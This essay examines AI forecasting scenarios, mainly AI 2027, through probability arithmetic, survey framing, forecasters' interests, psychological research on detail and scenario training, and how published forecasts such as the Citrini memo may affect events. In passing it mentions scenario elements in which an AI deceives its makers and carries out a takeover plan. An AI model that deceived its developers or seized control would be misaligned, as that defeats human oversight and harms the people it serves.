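Marcus also tried some arithmetic. He supposed that the scenario depends on eight unlikely developments, gave each a 5% chance and treated them as independent:

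0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004

Multiplying eight 5% chances gives about 1 in 26 billion, and Marcus concluded that he was far more likely to be hit by an asteroid. He offered the 5% as a generous guess, but the result depends heavily on it. At 50% each the result is 1 in 256, and at 80% it is about 1 in 6. The developments also aren't independent, because an AI that automates research makes the later inventions more likely. And the product is the chance of only this particular route to disaster. Kokotajlo agrees that the exact story is extremely unlikely, but he and Marcus disagree about how many other routes lead to a similar outcome.

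Some of Marcus's doubts have held up poorly. He saw only a small chance that reliable AI agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. His points about narrative technique don't depend on that forecast, because a story that turns out to be roughly right can still have persuaded people with techniques that would have worked just as well if it were wrong.

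### Surveys have framers too

Sun also mentions a critic who extends the charge to expert surveys, arguing that whoever designs a survey or scenario frames it to advance their own goals. A survey collects more opinions than a scenario written by one team, but somebody still decides whom to ask and what to ask them.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at two well-known surveys of AI researchers, from 2016 and 2022. Both surveys defined an expert as someone who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Only 21% of those invited replied in 2016, and 17% in 2022. Those who replied may have cared more about the subject than those who didn't. Also, a specialist in training neural networks has no special knowledge of how fast companies will adopt them.

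The wording of a question can matter just as much. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of what had happened. It reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) points out that these are different quantities. An expert who was certain that exactly 23% of panellists would choose "rapid progress" would answer 23%, while also being certain that most panellists would reject that description.

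These cases show that a survey's designers can influence a result that looks like plain data, but not that anyone did so to win an argument. The critic's claim that framing always serves the framers' goals needs evidence about motives, which is much harder to get.

### What a forecast does for the forecaster

Some sociologists study what a forecast achieves for the people who make it, rather than whether it is true. They call their field the sociology of expectations, the subject of a journal editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Harro van Lente, one of the co-authors, had argued in the 1990s that once enough people accept a technological promise, engineers and funders start to treat it as something they must deliver. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, explain that promises matter most early on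 because, before a technology has proved useful, its supporters have little else to keep investment coming.

AI research has worked this way from the start. Rehak (2025) recalls in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and their colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for research money. A forecast can also attract recruits, who want to work on something important, and bring legitimacy, because officials consult people who seem to know what is coming.

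Jens Beckert, an economic sociologist, calls the stories that investors rely on "fictional expectations". Nobody can calculate the return on a technology that doesn't exist, so investors act as if some account of the future were true. By "fictional" Beckert means that nobody can verify the account when they have to decide, not that it is false. AI 2027 is fiction in this sense, but so is any business plan, and so was Marcus's expectation that AI agents would spend years as unreliable demonstrations.

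*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) builds on Beckert and distinguishes deep hype from ordinary hype. In ordinary hype, people promise results soon, and the hype collapses when the results don't arrive. In deep hype, they promise to transform civilisation at some vague later date, so nobody can check the promise while they are raising money. A venture capital firm can profit by selling its stake at a higher price while the promise is still untested.

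The paper describes AGI as a technology without demonstrated feasibility, a description that was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now. But its analysis of funding doesn't depend on AGI being impossible, because promises that come true also raise money. AI 2027 doesn't fit the idea of deep hype well, because it gave dates, most of them less than three years away when it was published.

### Amodei's reasons for writing, and for not writing

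Optimistic forecasts are open to the same objections. The best-known is *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines what powerful AI could do for health, poverty and democracy. He begins by correcting the impression that he is a pessimist, which people form because he talks so much about risks. He says he concentrates on risks because they are all that stands between humanity and a very good future, and that most people underestimate how good that future could be.

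Amodei also explains why he had avoided the subject before, and *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) goes through his reasons in detail. He thought he could make more difference by talking about risks. He feared that praise for AI's benefits from an AI company would sound like propaganda, or seem to be distracting people from the dangers. He disliked leaders who talk like prophets bringing salvation. He also thought that talk of space travel and uploaded minds made people take the subject less seriously.

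In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei gave another reason for writing *Machines of Loving Grace*. He had wanted to give people "something inspiring to fight for", which he thought both enthusiasts for faster AI and safety advocates had failed to do. This purpose is openly persuasive. Kokotajlo, by contrast, says he had no particular lesson in mind when he wrote *AI 2027*.

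Amodei's worry about propaganda still applied when he published his essay. He ran a company that needed investors, and the essay would help it. Naming this conflict of interest helped readers but didn't remove it. He had decided that people's need for a hopeful picture outweighed the problem.

Amodei chose to describe a future in which AI goes well. Kokotajlo complained to Sun that Amodei assumed the safety problem away and gave no dates. Amodei guesses that AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, and says he is open to 1,000 years. These numbers make his vision look like the result of a calculation, but Barkett points out that no model produced the range. As with AI 2027, it is unknown whether readers take the path described as the default. Barkett says he studied how the essays work, not how people received them.

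Barkett compares Amodei's essay with *The Intelligence Age*, an essay about a tenth as long that Sam Altman of OpenAI published a few weeks earlier. He finds that both men present AGI as the next stage of history and mention risks without letting them change the conclusion. He also finds that both make their companies seem necessary without discussing business. Since the two are rivals with different styles, he attributes the resemblance partly to the position they share.

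That is plausible, but two essays can't establish it. Barkett would need to compare them with hopeful essays by people who don't run AI companies, since those people may write the same way. He is also too hard on Amodei's caveats. Amodei lists limits on what intelligence can achieve, such as the time experiments take, and partly because of them he predicts a tenfold speed-up instead of a hundredfold one. Barkett treats these limits mainly as a way to make the optimism look reasoned. If a critic reads every caveat that way, an author has no way to express honest uncertainty.

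### Who gains from which forecast

AI company leaders have the most obvious interest in publishing forecasts. They gain investment and staff if people expect AGI soon, and influence over regulation if officials think only they understand it. Warnings can also serve their interests. When Amodei published his second essay, on the dangers of AI, Quartz joked that he was speaking from "a podium built out of venture capital". Yet someone who runs an AI company and believes AI may cause a catastrophe ought to say so, and would look just as self-interested.

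Investors gain from excitement and can lose a lot from regulation, and they were represented on the AI 2027 team. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast version of Alexander's announcement lists Jonas Vollmer of Macroscopic Ventures, whose firm invested early in Anthropic, and cites the investment as proof of successful forecasting. The investment was a good forecast, but it also gave the firm a financial stake in a company whose future the scenario might affect. The direction of that effect is hard to say, because readers who believe AI 2027 might buy shares in AI companies or demand strict limits on them.

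Safety nonprofits don't sell AI, but they need donations, staff and attention. An organisation devoted to the risks of superintelligence would matter less if superintelligence were a century away. AI 2027 made its authors famous and brought them invitations to talk to powerful people. But the team published later dates when its estimates changed, even though this invited ridicule and made its subject seem less urgent.

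Critics have positions of their own. Marcus has argued for years that the industry relies too heavily on language models, and he has been proposing an international research project on other approaches since 2017. Readers support his newsletter, and he presented the change in Kokotajlo's dates as a vindication. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* criticises companies for making the present course of AI look inevitable, and the institute campaigns to change that course. Rehak wants people to see AI as a tool under human direction, which is also a story with political consequences. Huang works for Anthropic, although her criticism does not obviously help the company.

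Disqualifying every forecaster who has an interest would leave hardly anyone. An interest is a reason to check particular claims more carefully, but the reader still has to find the error. The claims to check most carefully are Amodei's assumption that AI will be safe, the AI Futures Project's predicted speed for the intelligence explosion, and Marcus's claim that current methods are reaching their limits.

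### Replies to the charge

Sun thinks the dates in AI 2027 are good evidence of sincerity. The authors knew that people would mock them for every miss, and she doubts they would risk that for a future they didn't expect. Dai had predicted that they would excuse any misses by saying the general trend still held. But the team has moved its dates in public several times, and Marcus's headline shows that this drew criticism. However, people can sincerely expect a future and still choose to publicise it because it alarms them. The risk of embarrassment discourages lying, but it does much less to correct this bias in what people choose to write about.

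Kokotajlo also says that the team first decided what happens in the story, as its best guess, and that Alexander then made it more entertaining. Alexander says he can't take credit for the forecast. The two stages overlapped a little, because Alexander was rewriting the text while the team was still working through readers' comments. Nobody has pointed to an event that the team changed for dramatic effect, so the reply answers the accusation that they invented a thriller, but it doesn't address how the thrilling style affects readers.

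At the branch, readers choose between a green button for the slowdown and a red one for the race, and some critics also take this layout as advice to the White House. Even people who share the authors' fears found the labelling unclear. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), published on the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be disastrous, called the slowdown ending an "exercise in hope". It does not object to such exercises if their authors flag them.

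A third defence is that withholding forecasts also favours some interests. *The practical value of flawed models* argues that most people react far too little to the prospect of advanced AI, and that telling them to ignore uncertain forecasts leaves this error uncorrected. If independent researchers stopped publishing, the public would still hear about the future from Altman, Amodei and their investors. This is a strong argument for publishing forecasts, but it doesn't favour any particular format.

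Nobody has produced evidence that the authors bent their predictions to suit a cause, so the accusation of disguised advocacy fails in that sense. The complaint about selection and presentation is much stronger. The team could have answered a good part of it with little effort by putting each author's median year and a rough probability for each ending at the top of the first page, and by marking the decisions in the story that real people could still make differently.

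## Does a detailed story improve judgement or distort it?

A vivid story can change what people believe even when they know its authors are unsure, so putting probabilities at the top of the first page might not be enough to prevent this. The AI Futures Project thinks the detail mostly helps, because it clears up more of a writer's confusion than abstract argument does. Critics reply that each added detail makes a forecast less likely to come true but easier to believe. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on LessWrong, ends with a question to readers about how many details their favourite futurist adds.

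The AI Futures Project accepts much of the psychology behind this criticism. In a footnote to its essay on scenario scrutiny, it warns that people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them, and that someone who has described one future in great detail will find it easier to imagine than the futures they haven't written. Detail can both help and mislead, and the disagreement is about which effect is larger.

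### The arithmetic of a long story

Suppose a story has ten steps, each 80% likely if all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

With twenty steps at 90% each, it is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Every step seems very likely, but each story as a whole has only about a one in nine or one in eight chance of coming true. A reader who accepts the steps one at a time can easily miss this.

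The arithmetic is much less informative about the story's broad claim, because many paths can lead to the same outcome. Suppose someone wants to know whether the American government will take over a leading AI company and considers two ways it could happen. The numbers are invented.

| | Path through theft | Path through accident |
|---|---|---|
| First step | China steals the company's model: 40% | China doesn't steal it: 60% |
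| Second step | The government finds out: 70% | A serious AI accident happens: 50% |
| Third step | The government takes over: 50% | The government takes over: 60% |
| Whole path | 14% | 18% |

The paths can't both happen, so their probabilities add up to 32%. This makes a takeover much more likely than either story about it, and any further paths would raise the total. Suppose we add to the first story that the theft happens in February and that the president announces the takeover on television. If these details together are 10% likely given the rest of the story, the story's probability falls from 14% to 1.4%, but a takeover is still 32% likely.

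Earlier steps can also make later ones more likely. If ten events are each 50% likely and independent, the chance that all ten happen is about 0.1%. But if the first is 50% likely and each later one is 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance is 19%.

However, having many paths to an outcome raises its probability less when they all depend on the same step. A thousand stories that begin with an intelligence explosion can't together be more likely than the explosion itself. Erdil, who doubts that an explosion will come soon, could accept everything else in these stories and still think it unlikely that any of them will happen. A critic who wants to refute a scenario's broad claim should look for a shared step like this instead of counting details.

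### Experiments on added detail

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice as a student, to 142 undergraduates and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. When another group had to say which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% still chose the feminist bank teller.

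In an experiment in the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students in April 1982 about events that might happen in 1983. In July, they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Each person saw an event either alone or together with a possible cause. The table gives the geometric means of their estimates.

| Who answered | Event alone | Event with a cause |
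|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and American consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

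The forecasters rated a diplomatic break as more than three times as likely when the question also included an invasion, although the question without the invasion counted any diplomatic break, whether or not there was an invasion.

Motives have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman told students about a convicted smuggler under police investigation and asked them to rank the possible findings by likelihood. When the findings included that he had killed an employee, 23% thought this more likely than that he was a drug addict. The share rose to 50% when the finding added that he had done it to stop the employee talking to the police. AI scenarios are full of motives, such as an AI's reasons for deceiving its makers or a president's reasons for signing a treaty, which probably make the events more convincing in the same way.

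Some participants in the Linda experiment may have understood "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to that option, 57% still rated the combination as more likely. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this misunderstanding can't explain the Istanbul results, because nobody there saw both versions.

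Another explanation is that the extra detail improved the forecasters' judgement. Reading about Poland reminded them of a route to a diplomatic break that the others may not have considered. In that case, the others' estimate of 0.14% was too low given what they knew. The oil question fits this explanation. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the extra detail had less effect there because a large fall in oil consumption already makes people think of high prices.

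A reminder improves judgement if people raise their estimate by about as much as the new route warrants. The experiment can't show whether the forecasters did, because nobody knows what the right probability was. Tversky and Kahneman also designed their problems to produce errors, so the results don't show how often people make such errors in ordinary life.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but were a misleading way to estimate probabilities. They also noted that scenarios are biased towards plans succeeding, which matters a great deal for AI. A plan succeeds through a series of likely steps, which makes a good story, but it can fail in many ways that are each unlikely. In the race ending of AI 2027, the AI's plan to take over works. A version in which a stupid accident stopped it would seem arbitrary, yet all the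 versions in which it fails might together be more likely. The same bias favours Plan A, in which the governments' plan succeeds.

### Imagining an event

Imagining an event may make it seem more likely even without a plausible cause. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) had undergraduates imagine the outcome of the 1976 presidential election before the vote, and the outcome they pictured then seemed more likely to them. Reynolds and co-authors list several similar findings. In one, people who had imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime believed more strongly that it could happen to them, and the exercise also affected how they responded to later requests.

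But Reynolds and co-authors found that imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. This happened when they asked people to imagine catching a disease that was hard to picture. A writer who gets stuck, as Shlegeris did on slow takeoffs, may likewise judge the scenario less likely.

These studies measured how likely an event seemed, so they don't show whether people's estimates became more accurate. If someone has never thought about a real danger, imagining it could correct an estimate that was far too low.

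### Tetlock's scenario exercise

Philip Tetlock also tested accuracy, in work he described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He collected forecasts from political experts over almost 20 years and divided the experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many smaller ideas that may conflict. Foxes were generally the better forecasters. Tetlock then asked some of his experts to imagine a wide range of futures and what might cause them, the kind of exercise that consultants sell as a cure for overconfidence. One exercise was about whether Canada would break up and another was about the Japanese economy.

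Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes the Canadian exercise. The experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, and these added up to 100%. They then considered more specific possibilities that combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. The probabilities they gave for these added up to 158% on average, and the foxes' to 209%. Only one of the possibilities could come true, so any total above 100% was wrong whatever happened to Canada.

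The exercise also raised the experts' probabilities for events that didn't happen, according to the economist Bryan Caplan's account on Econlib (2006). Foxes who specialised in the topic made the largest errors. Hedgehogs' habit of scoffing at odd possibilities protected them, and Caplan concludes that it isn't hard to make people too open-minded.

Consultants often end these exercises by asking people to adjust their probabilities until they total 100%. When the foxes did this, they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. To see how the adjustment can fail, suppose an expert starts with a 20% chance that Canada breaks up and an 80% chance that it stays together. After picturing several ways it could break up, the expert raises the total chance of a break-up to 78% but leaves the chance of staying together at 80%. Dividing both by 1.58 brings the total back to 100%, but the chance of a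 break-up is now 49%, more than double the original estimate.

Two topics are too few to show that such exercises usually make forecasts worse. In the Canadian case, the experts thought about a dramatic change that didn't occur. Quebec voted against sovereignty in 1995 by only about one percentage point, and if the vote had gone the other way, the experts' higher estimates might have looked wise. The impossible totals are better evidence of a problem, because they don't depend on the result of the vote.

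### Training that improved accuracy

The best evidence in favour of scenarios comes from a later project that also involved Tetlock. In 2011 an American intelligence research agency began a forecasting tournament, with questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would stop being Italy's prime minister before 2012. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to receive about 45 minutes of scenario training, the same amount of training in probability, or no training, and reported the results in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014).

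The researchers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better: someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. In the first year, people with scenario training forecast more accurately than people with no training, and people with probability training did slightly better still. Among people who worked alone, the average scores in the first week of a question were 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training.

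Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, analysed data from the same year but included only people who had attempted more than 30 questions. Scenario training improved scores by 11% and probability training by 10%, with no significant difference between the two. Mellers and colleagues compared several times as many people, so they were more likely to detect a small advantage for probability training. In both papers, scenario training beat no training.

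The tournament's scenario training taught people to question their assumptions, look for the main causes, and consider plausible best and worst cases before choosing a range they were 95% sure of. It also warned them about probabilities that add up to more than 100%, the error Tetlock's experts had made. The questions stayed open for an average of about 100 days. The tournament is good evidence that a careful, short version of scenario thinking can improve short-range forecasts, but writing a story like AI 2027, which follows a new technology year by year, is a very different exercise, and nobody in the tournament had to do it.

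In the fourth year of the tournament, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which kinds of reasoning they had used. Chang and colleagues found that those who compared the question with similar past cases were more accurate, while thinking about wildcards and accidents made no significant difference. The forecasters chose their own questions and methods, so these results may not show cause and effect. Still, the method associated with greater accuracy is hard to apply to AI scenarios, which describe events with few close precedents.

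### Evidence on scenario planning

Testing whether full scenario planning improves accuracy is harder, partly because planners don't claim to predict anything. *Comparing Political Futures* describes how planners use this disclaimer to avoid the debate about whether social science can predict. Researchers can't score the accuracy of a set of futures without probabilities.

Planners also hope that scenario planning will reduce biases such as tunnel vision and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to one's first assumption. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) calls the evidence for this "mixed". fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of prediction methods, finds robust evidence for forecasting by people selected and trained to do it. It classes scenarios separately, as foresight, which is meant to improve planning in the present.

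Much of the encouraging evidence for stories doesn't measure accuracy. The healthcare experiment measured breadth, and the feedback survey from the 2024 scenario workshop measured satisfaction. Both are worth having, but considering more possibilities doesn't always improve accuracy. When Tetlock's foxes did so, their forecasts got worse.

### Writers and readers, one story and several

AI 2027 went through discarded drafts and tabletop exercises, and seeing these other versions gave its writers some protection against being swayed by their own story. Lifland's median for AGI was still well after 2027, but he might have given an even later date if he hadn't spent a year on the story. New AI systems also came out during that year, and nobody has separated their effect on the writers' views from the effect of writing.

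Readers don't see the discarded drafts, so they are more like the forecasters in Istanbul, who read about a cause that somebody else had chosen. A scenario gives new information to someone who has never considered that AI might automate AI research, and if it raises their estimate of the danger, the new estimate may well be better. A specialist who already knows the argument learns much less, so if the story makes them substantially more worried, they should suspect that the vivid detail is responsible.

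A single scenario also draws attention away from futures nobody has written about. Publishing several should help, but only if they differ in the ways that matter. A reader would probably think an AI takeover more likely after reading ten different takeover stories than after reading one, much as Tetlock's experts gave higher total probabilities when they considered more paths.

Herman Kahn wanted planners to consider more than the most probable course of events. In Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, he argues that history often takes turns that most observers would have found implausible beforehand, and sometimes even afterwards. Following his advice gives planners a wider range of futures, but no estimate of how likely each one is. A reader who treats a deliberately strange scenario as a forecast will be misled.

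### Branches, probabilities and reviewers

Kokotajlo's remedy for false certainty is to publish more branches. The branch in AI 2027 comes too late to reduce that certainty much. By the time the committee votes, AI has already automated most AI research, so both endings include the intelligence explosion. The second ending may make readers less sure of disaster, but it gives them no reason to be less sure of the explosion. An earlier branch that delays the explosion, as Yitzi's timeline does, would reduce false certainty more.

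Writing good branches takes a lot of work. Abdelwahed and colleagues say scenario workshops usually produce only three to five stories, and they wrote a program that generates many more. The user specifies what kinds of events can happen, and the program finds the outcomes that a limited number of events can lead to. One test started from relations between six countries in January 2021 and allowed five events. The program put five of the 15 possible pairs at war, including all three that had gone to war by January 2026. In a test on supply chains, it included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

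These tests measured breadth, and the researchers designed them after the events had happened. The program is also designed not to rank its stories by likelihood. It could give an AI forecaster more branches to think about, but the forecaster would still have to estimate their probabilities.

Putting probabilities into a story is awkward. The AI Futures Project gives the example of writing that "with 38% probability" the United States nationalises AGI. Authors can put them in a table beside the story instead. Tversky and Kahneman found that the form of a question affects how well people estimate such numbers. They asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second number can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students gave a higher one. Only 25% made this mistake when asked how many of 100 men were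 in each group, and 11% did when they also had to estimate first how many of the men were over 55.

An AI scenario could use the same format, giving the number of possible futures out of 100 in which AI automates AI research by 2030, and the number of those futures in which people lose control of it. It should also include a number for futures that fit none of the stories. Tetlock's results suggest writing down estimates before starting on the story, since correcting the total afterwards didn't restore the foxes' accuracy.

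Sarma and colleagues propose combining scenarios with conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event under each of several policies. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't help an official choose a policy unless the official also knows how each policy would change that chance. Conditional forecasts would make a scenario more useful for decisions, but they are harder to check because only one of the policies will be tried.

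Outside reviewers can find mistakes that the authors have stopped noticing. Mellers and colleagues found that people forecast more accurately in teams than alone, which is some reason to expect discussion to help. But reviewers can also make a scenario more convincing without making it more likely, because when they find a gap in the story, the author usually fills it with an explanation. Tversky and Kahneman compare this to a lawyer who guesses at a missing motive, which makes the case more coherent although each guess can only lower its probability.

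Kokotajlo suggested to Wei Dai that the AI might be poor at office politics. Adding this detail to the story would have satisfied some readers, but it would also have been one more thing that had to be true for the forecast to be right. Reviewers could keep such details from distorting their judgement by giving their own probabilities for the main events before they read the draft.

These remedies are reasonable guesses that researchers haven't tested on full AI scenarios. No one knows whether readers of AI 2027 give its main events higher probabilities than readers of a plain summary of the same argument, or whether a second ending or a table of probabilities changes their answers. Field's experiment with an excerpt from *Situational Awareness* came closest, but it measured agreement with general statements about AI risk. Testing accuracy will take longer because, as Sarma and colleagues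 note, the field has few forecasts whose outcomes are known. But researchers could already ask readers for the probabilities of several mutually exclusive outcomes and see whether a vivid scenario pushes the total above 100%.

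## Can publishing a forecast change what happens?

Publishing an AI forecast may change what happens, unlike predicting an eclipse. A scenario that changes what readers believe may also change what they do, and some of those readers run the companies and governments it describes. AI companies may even train their models on the scenario.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it come true. His example was an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their money, which no bank could pay out all at once, and the bank fails. Whoever started the rumour can then point to the closed bank as proof of having been right. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever anyone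 predicts.

A forecast can be partly self-fulfilling without starting out false. For example, an event might be 30% likely before the forecast is published and 40% likely afterward. A self-defeating forecast makes the event less likely. Merton mentioned this kind only in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy", but people who issue warnings hope to produce it. AI 2027 would welcome readers taking its scenario seriously enough to make it wrong.

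In principle, a forecaster can allow for the reaction. Suppose an accident is 60% likely if nobody publishes a warning, and every 10 points of published risk lead people to take precautions that cut the real risk by 4 points. A forecaster who publishes 60% will be wrong, because the risk falls to 36%. The number that is still correct after people have reacted satisfies

p = 0.6 − 0.4p

which gives about 43%. But the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react, and for AI nobody even knows whether a frightening forecast makes them slow down or speed up.

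### Companies and governments in a race

In one of Merton's examples, two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Each builds up its defences and mistakes the other's for preparations to attack, so the expectation of war helps to cause it. A scenario in which America and China race to superintelligence could work the same way. If readers in Washington decide that they have to win, and readers in Beijing notice, both governments will have better evidence of a race than the scenario gave them.

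Kokotajlo has said that this worry keeps him up at night a bit. He told jasmi.news that he expects companies to cite AI 2027 when they cut corners on safety, and to say "But China!" or that some other company cares even less. His first defence is that they would be rationalising what they already wanted to do. Without AI 2027 they would find another excuse, so he doubts that it changes their behaviour much.

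This argument is plausible for the leading companies, whose heads were predicting AGI within a few years before AI 2027 came out. It is less convincing for officials who first came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in a story where a two-month lead over China matters enormously. The argument also limits the good the scenario can do. If companies are only looking for excuses, a warning won't slow them down either, so the benefit has to come from voters and governments. Kokotajlo puts his hopes in the wider public, but that public includes the officials most likely to think in terms of a race.

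His other defence is his comparison with the bus heading for a cliff, but that comparison leaves out competition. The head of an AI company who thinks a careless rival is about to build superintelligence can fully believe the warning and still speed up, to build it first and more safely.

Warnings about advanced AI seem to have sped up its development before. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s. In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, and he had an interest in presenting his company as the natural result of the warnings. Still, he was in a position to know why OpenAI's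 founders started it, and nobody has comparable testimony about AI 2027.

*Situational Awareness* is a simpler case because Aschenbrenner argued that America had to stay ahead of China, so people who cite the essay as a reason to race are reading it correctly. He also predicted that the American government would end up running an AGI project. Five months after he published, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The timing suggests that the essay may have had some influence, but the commission's job is to look for risks from China, and it could easily have reached this view without him.

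There is less evidence that AI 2027 changed events. The scenario may not have influenced Vice President Vance's remark about China. No company has published a memo or investor pitch that uses AI 2027 as a reason to hurry, but companies keep such documents private, so this is only weak evidence that none exists.

The team has since tried to make its forecasts harder to use as an argument for racing. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI will probably become able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, and calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. It adds that China could probably steal the method for training such an AI, and perhaps the finished model. If so, a company that hurries to beat China may be developing the AI for both countries. AI 2027 also includes a theft, but OpenBrain uses the stolen model as a reason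 to keep going.

### Money

Forecasts can also affect investment. If investors expect AGI soon, AI companies can raise more money, buy more computing power and perhaps build AGI sooner. Kokotajlo worries about this too, though he doubts that AI 2027 would help companies raise much more than they could have without it.

The best-documented fundraising is Aschenbrenner's own. After publishing his essay, he started an investment fund with the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to Fortune. The essay surely helped, though investors may have cared as much about his contacts and his time at OpenAI. The fund's effect on AI development is also indirect. When a fund buys existing shares in a chip company, the money goes to the previous owner, and the company benefits only if a higher share price makes it easier to raise money later. The fund is also small compared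 with the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that technology companies were already spending on data centres.

A frightening scenario can make investors sell. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the small research firm Citrini Research and its co-author Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028, when AI has replaced so many office workers that consumers have stopped spending. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that in the story unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by 38%.

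The next day, the Dow Jones fell by more than 800 points, or a little under 2%. According to Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%, and IBM lost 13%. Citrini had stated at the top of the memo that it was a scenario and not a prediction (Invezz, *Citrini's 'thought exercise' on AI sparks selloff in Visa, DoorDash, others*). DePorre (2026), writing that afternoon, called the memo the primary reason for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused" by a self-published work of fiction.

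According to TheStreet Pro, most of the financial media blamed that day's fall on President Trump's efforts to save his tariffs, though its own commentator thought fear of AI was a bigger cause. Investors had already sold shares in several waves over the previous year because of worries about AI. FXStreet (2026) attributed the fall to how investors had placed their money, arguing that a story about unemployment in 2028 could hardly have moved prices unless expectations were already too high.

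News about AI products makes the memo's effect even harder to isolate. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) measures how far share prices departed from their usual relation to the market around several events involving AI agents, including one on 24 February. The sharpest falls were in companies that stood to lose revenue if AI sped up the modernisation of old systems. But the main measurement runs from the day before the event to the day after, so it includes Monday 23 February, when investors were reading the Citrini memo. A fall in a software company's shares during those three days could be due to the memo, the product news or both.

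The economist Paul Krugman compared the reaction to Citrini's forecast with the reaction to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened some listeners who took it for news. Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* describes thousands of Americans fleeing their homes and packing churches. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic. Journalists may have overstated Citrini's effect for the same reason, since a forecast that crashes the market makes a more interesting story than a nervous market that falls for several reasons.

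Even if the memo caused the whole fall, it would not have been self-fulfilling in Merton's sense. Investors may have sold because they expected other readers to sell, much as the depositors in Merton's example withdrew their money because they expected others to. But a bank fails when its depositors leave, whereas IBM doesn't lose its customers when its share price drops. The memo would bring about its own forecast only if the lower prices led to mass unemployment, for example because struggling companies replaced staff with AI to save money. Lower prices could also make the forecast less likely to come true, if frightened investors stopped funding AI. Nobody has shown that either happened.

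The memo provoked rebuttals within days. The trading firm Citadel Securities published one that used current jobs data and argued that replacing office workers so fast would take enormous computing power. A round-up by the CHRO Association, an organisation for heads of human resources, includes the economist Marco Annunziata's view that investors mainly fear the opposite, that AI will pay off too slowly to justify its cost. It also quotes the analyst Rupak Ghose, who wondered whether newsletters that can drive down a whole industry's shares now threaten markets more than AI does. Citrini's founder said he would never have released the memo for free if he had known it could move the market, according to *The founder of Citrini expressed shock over its AI prediction* (2026).

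### Training data

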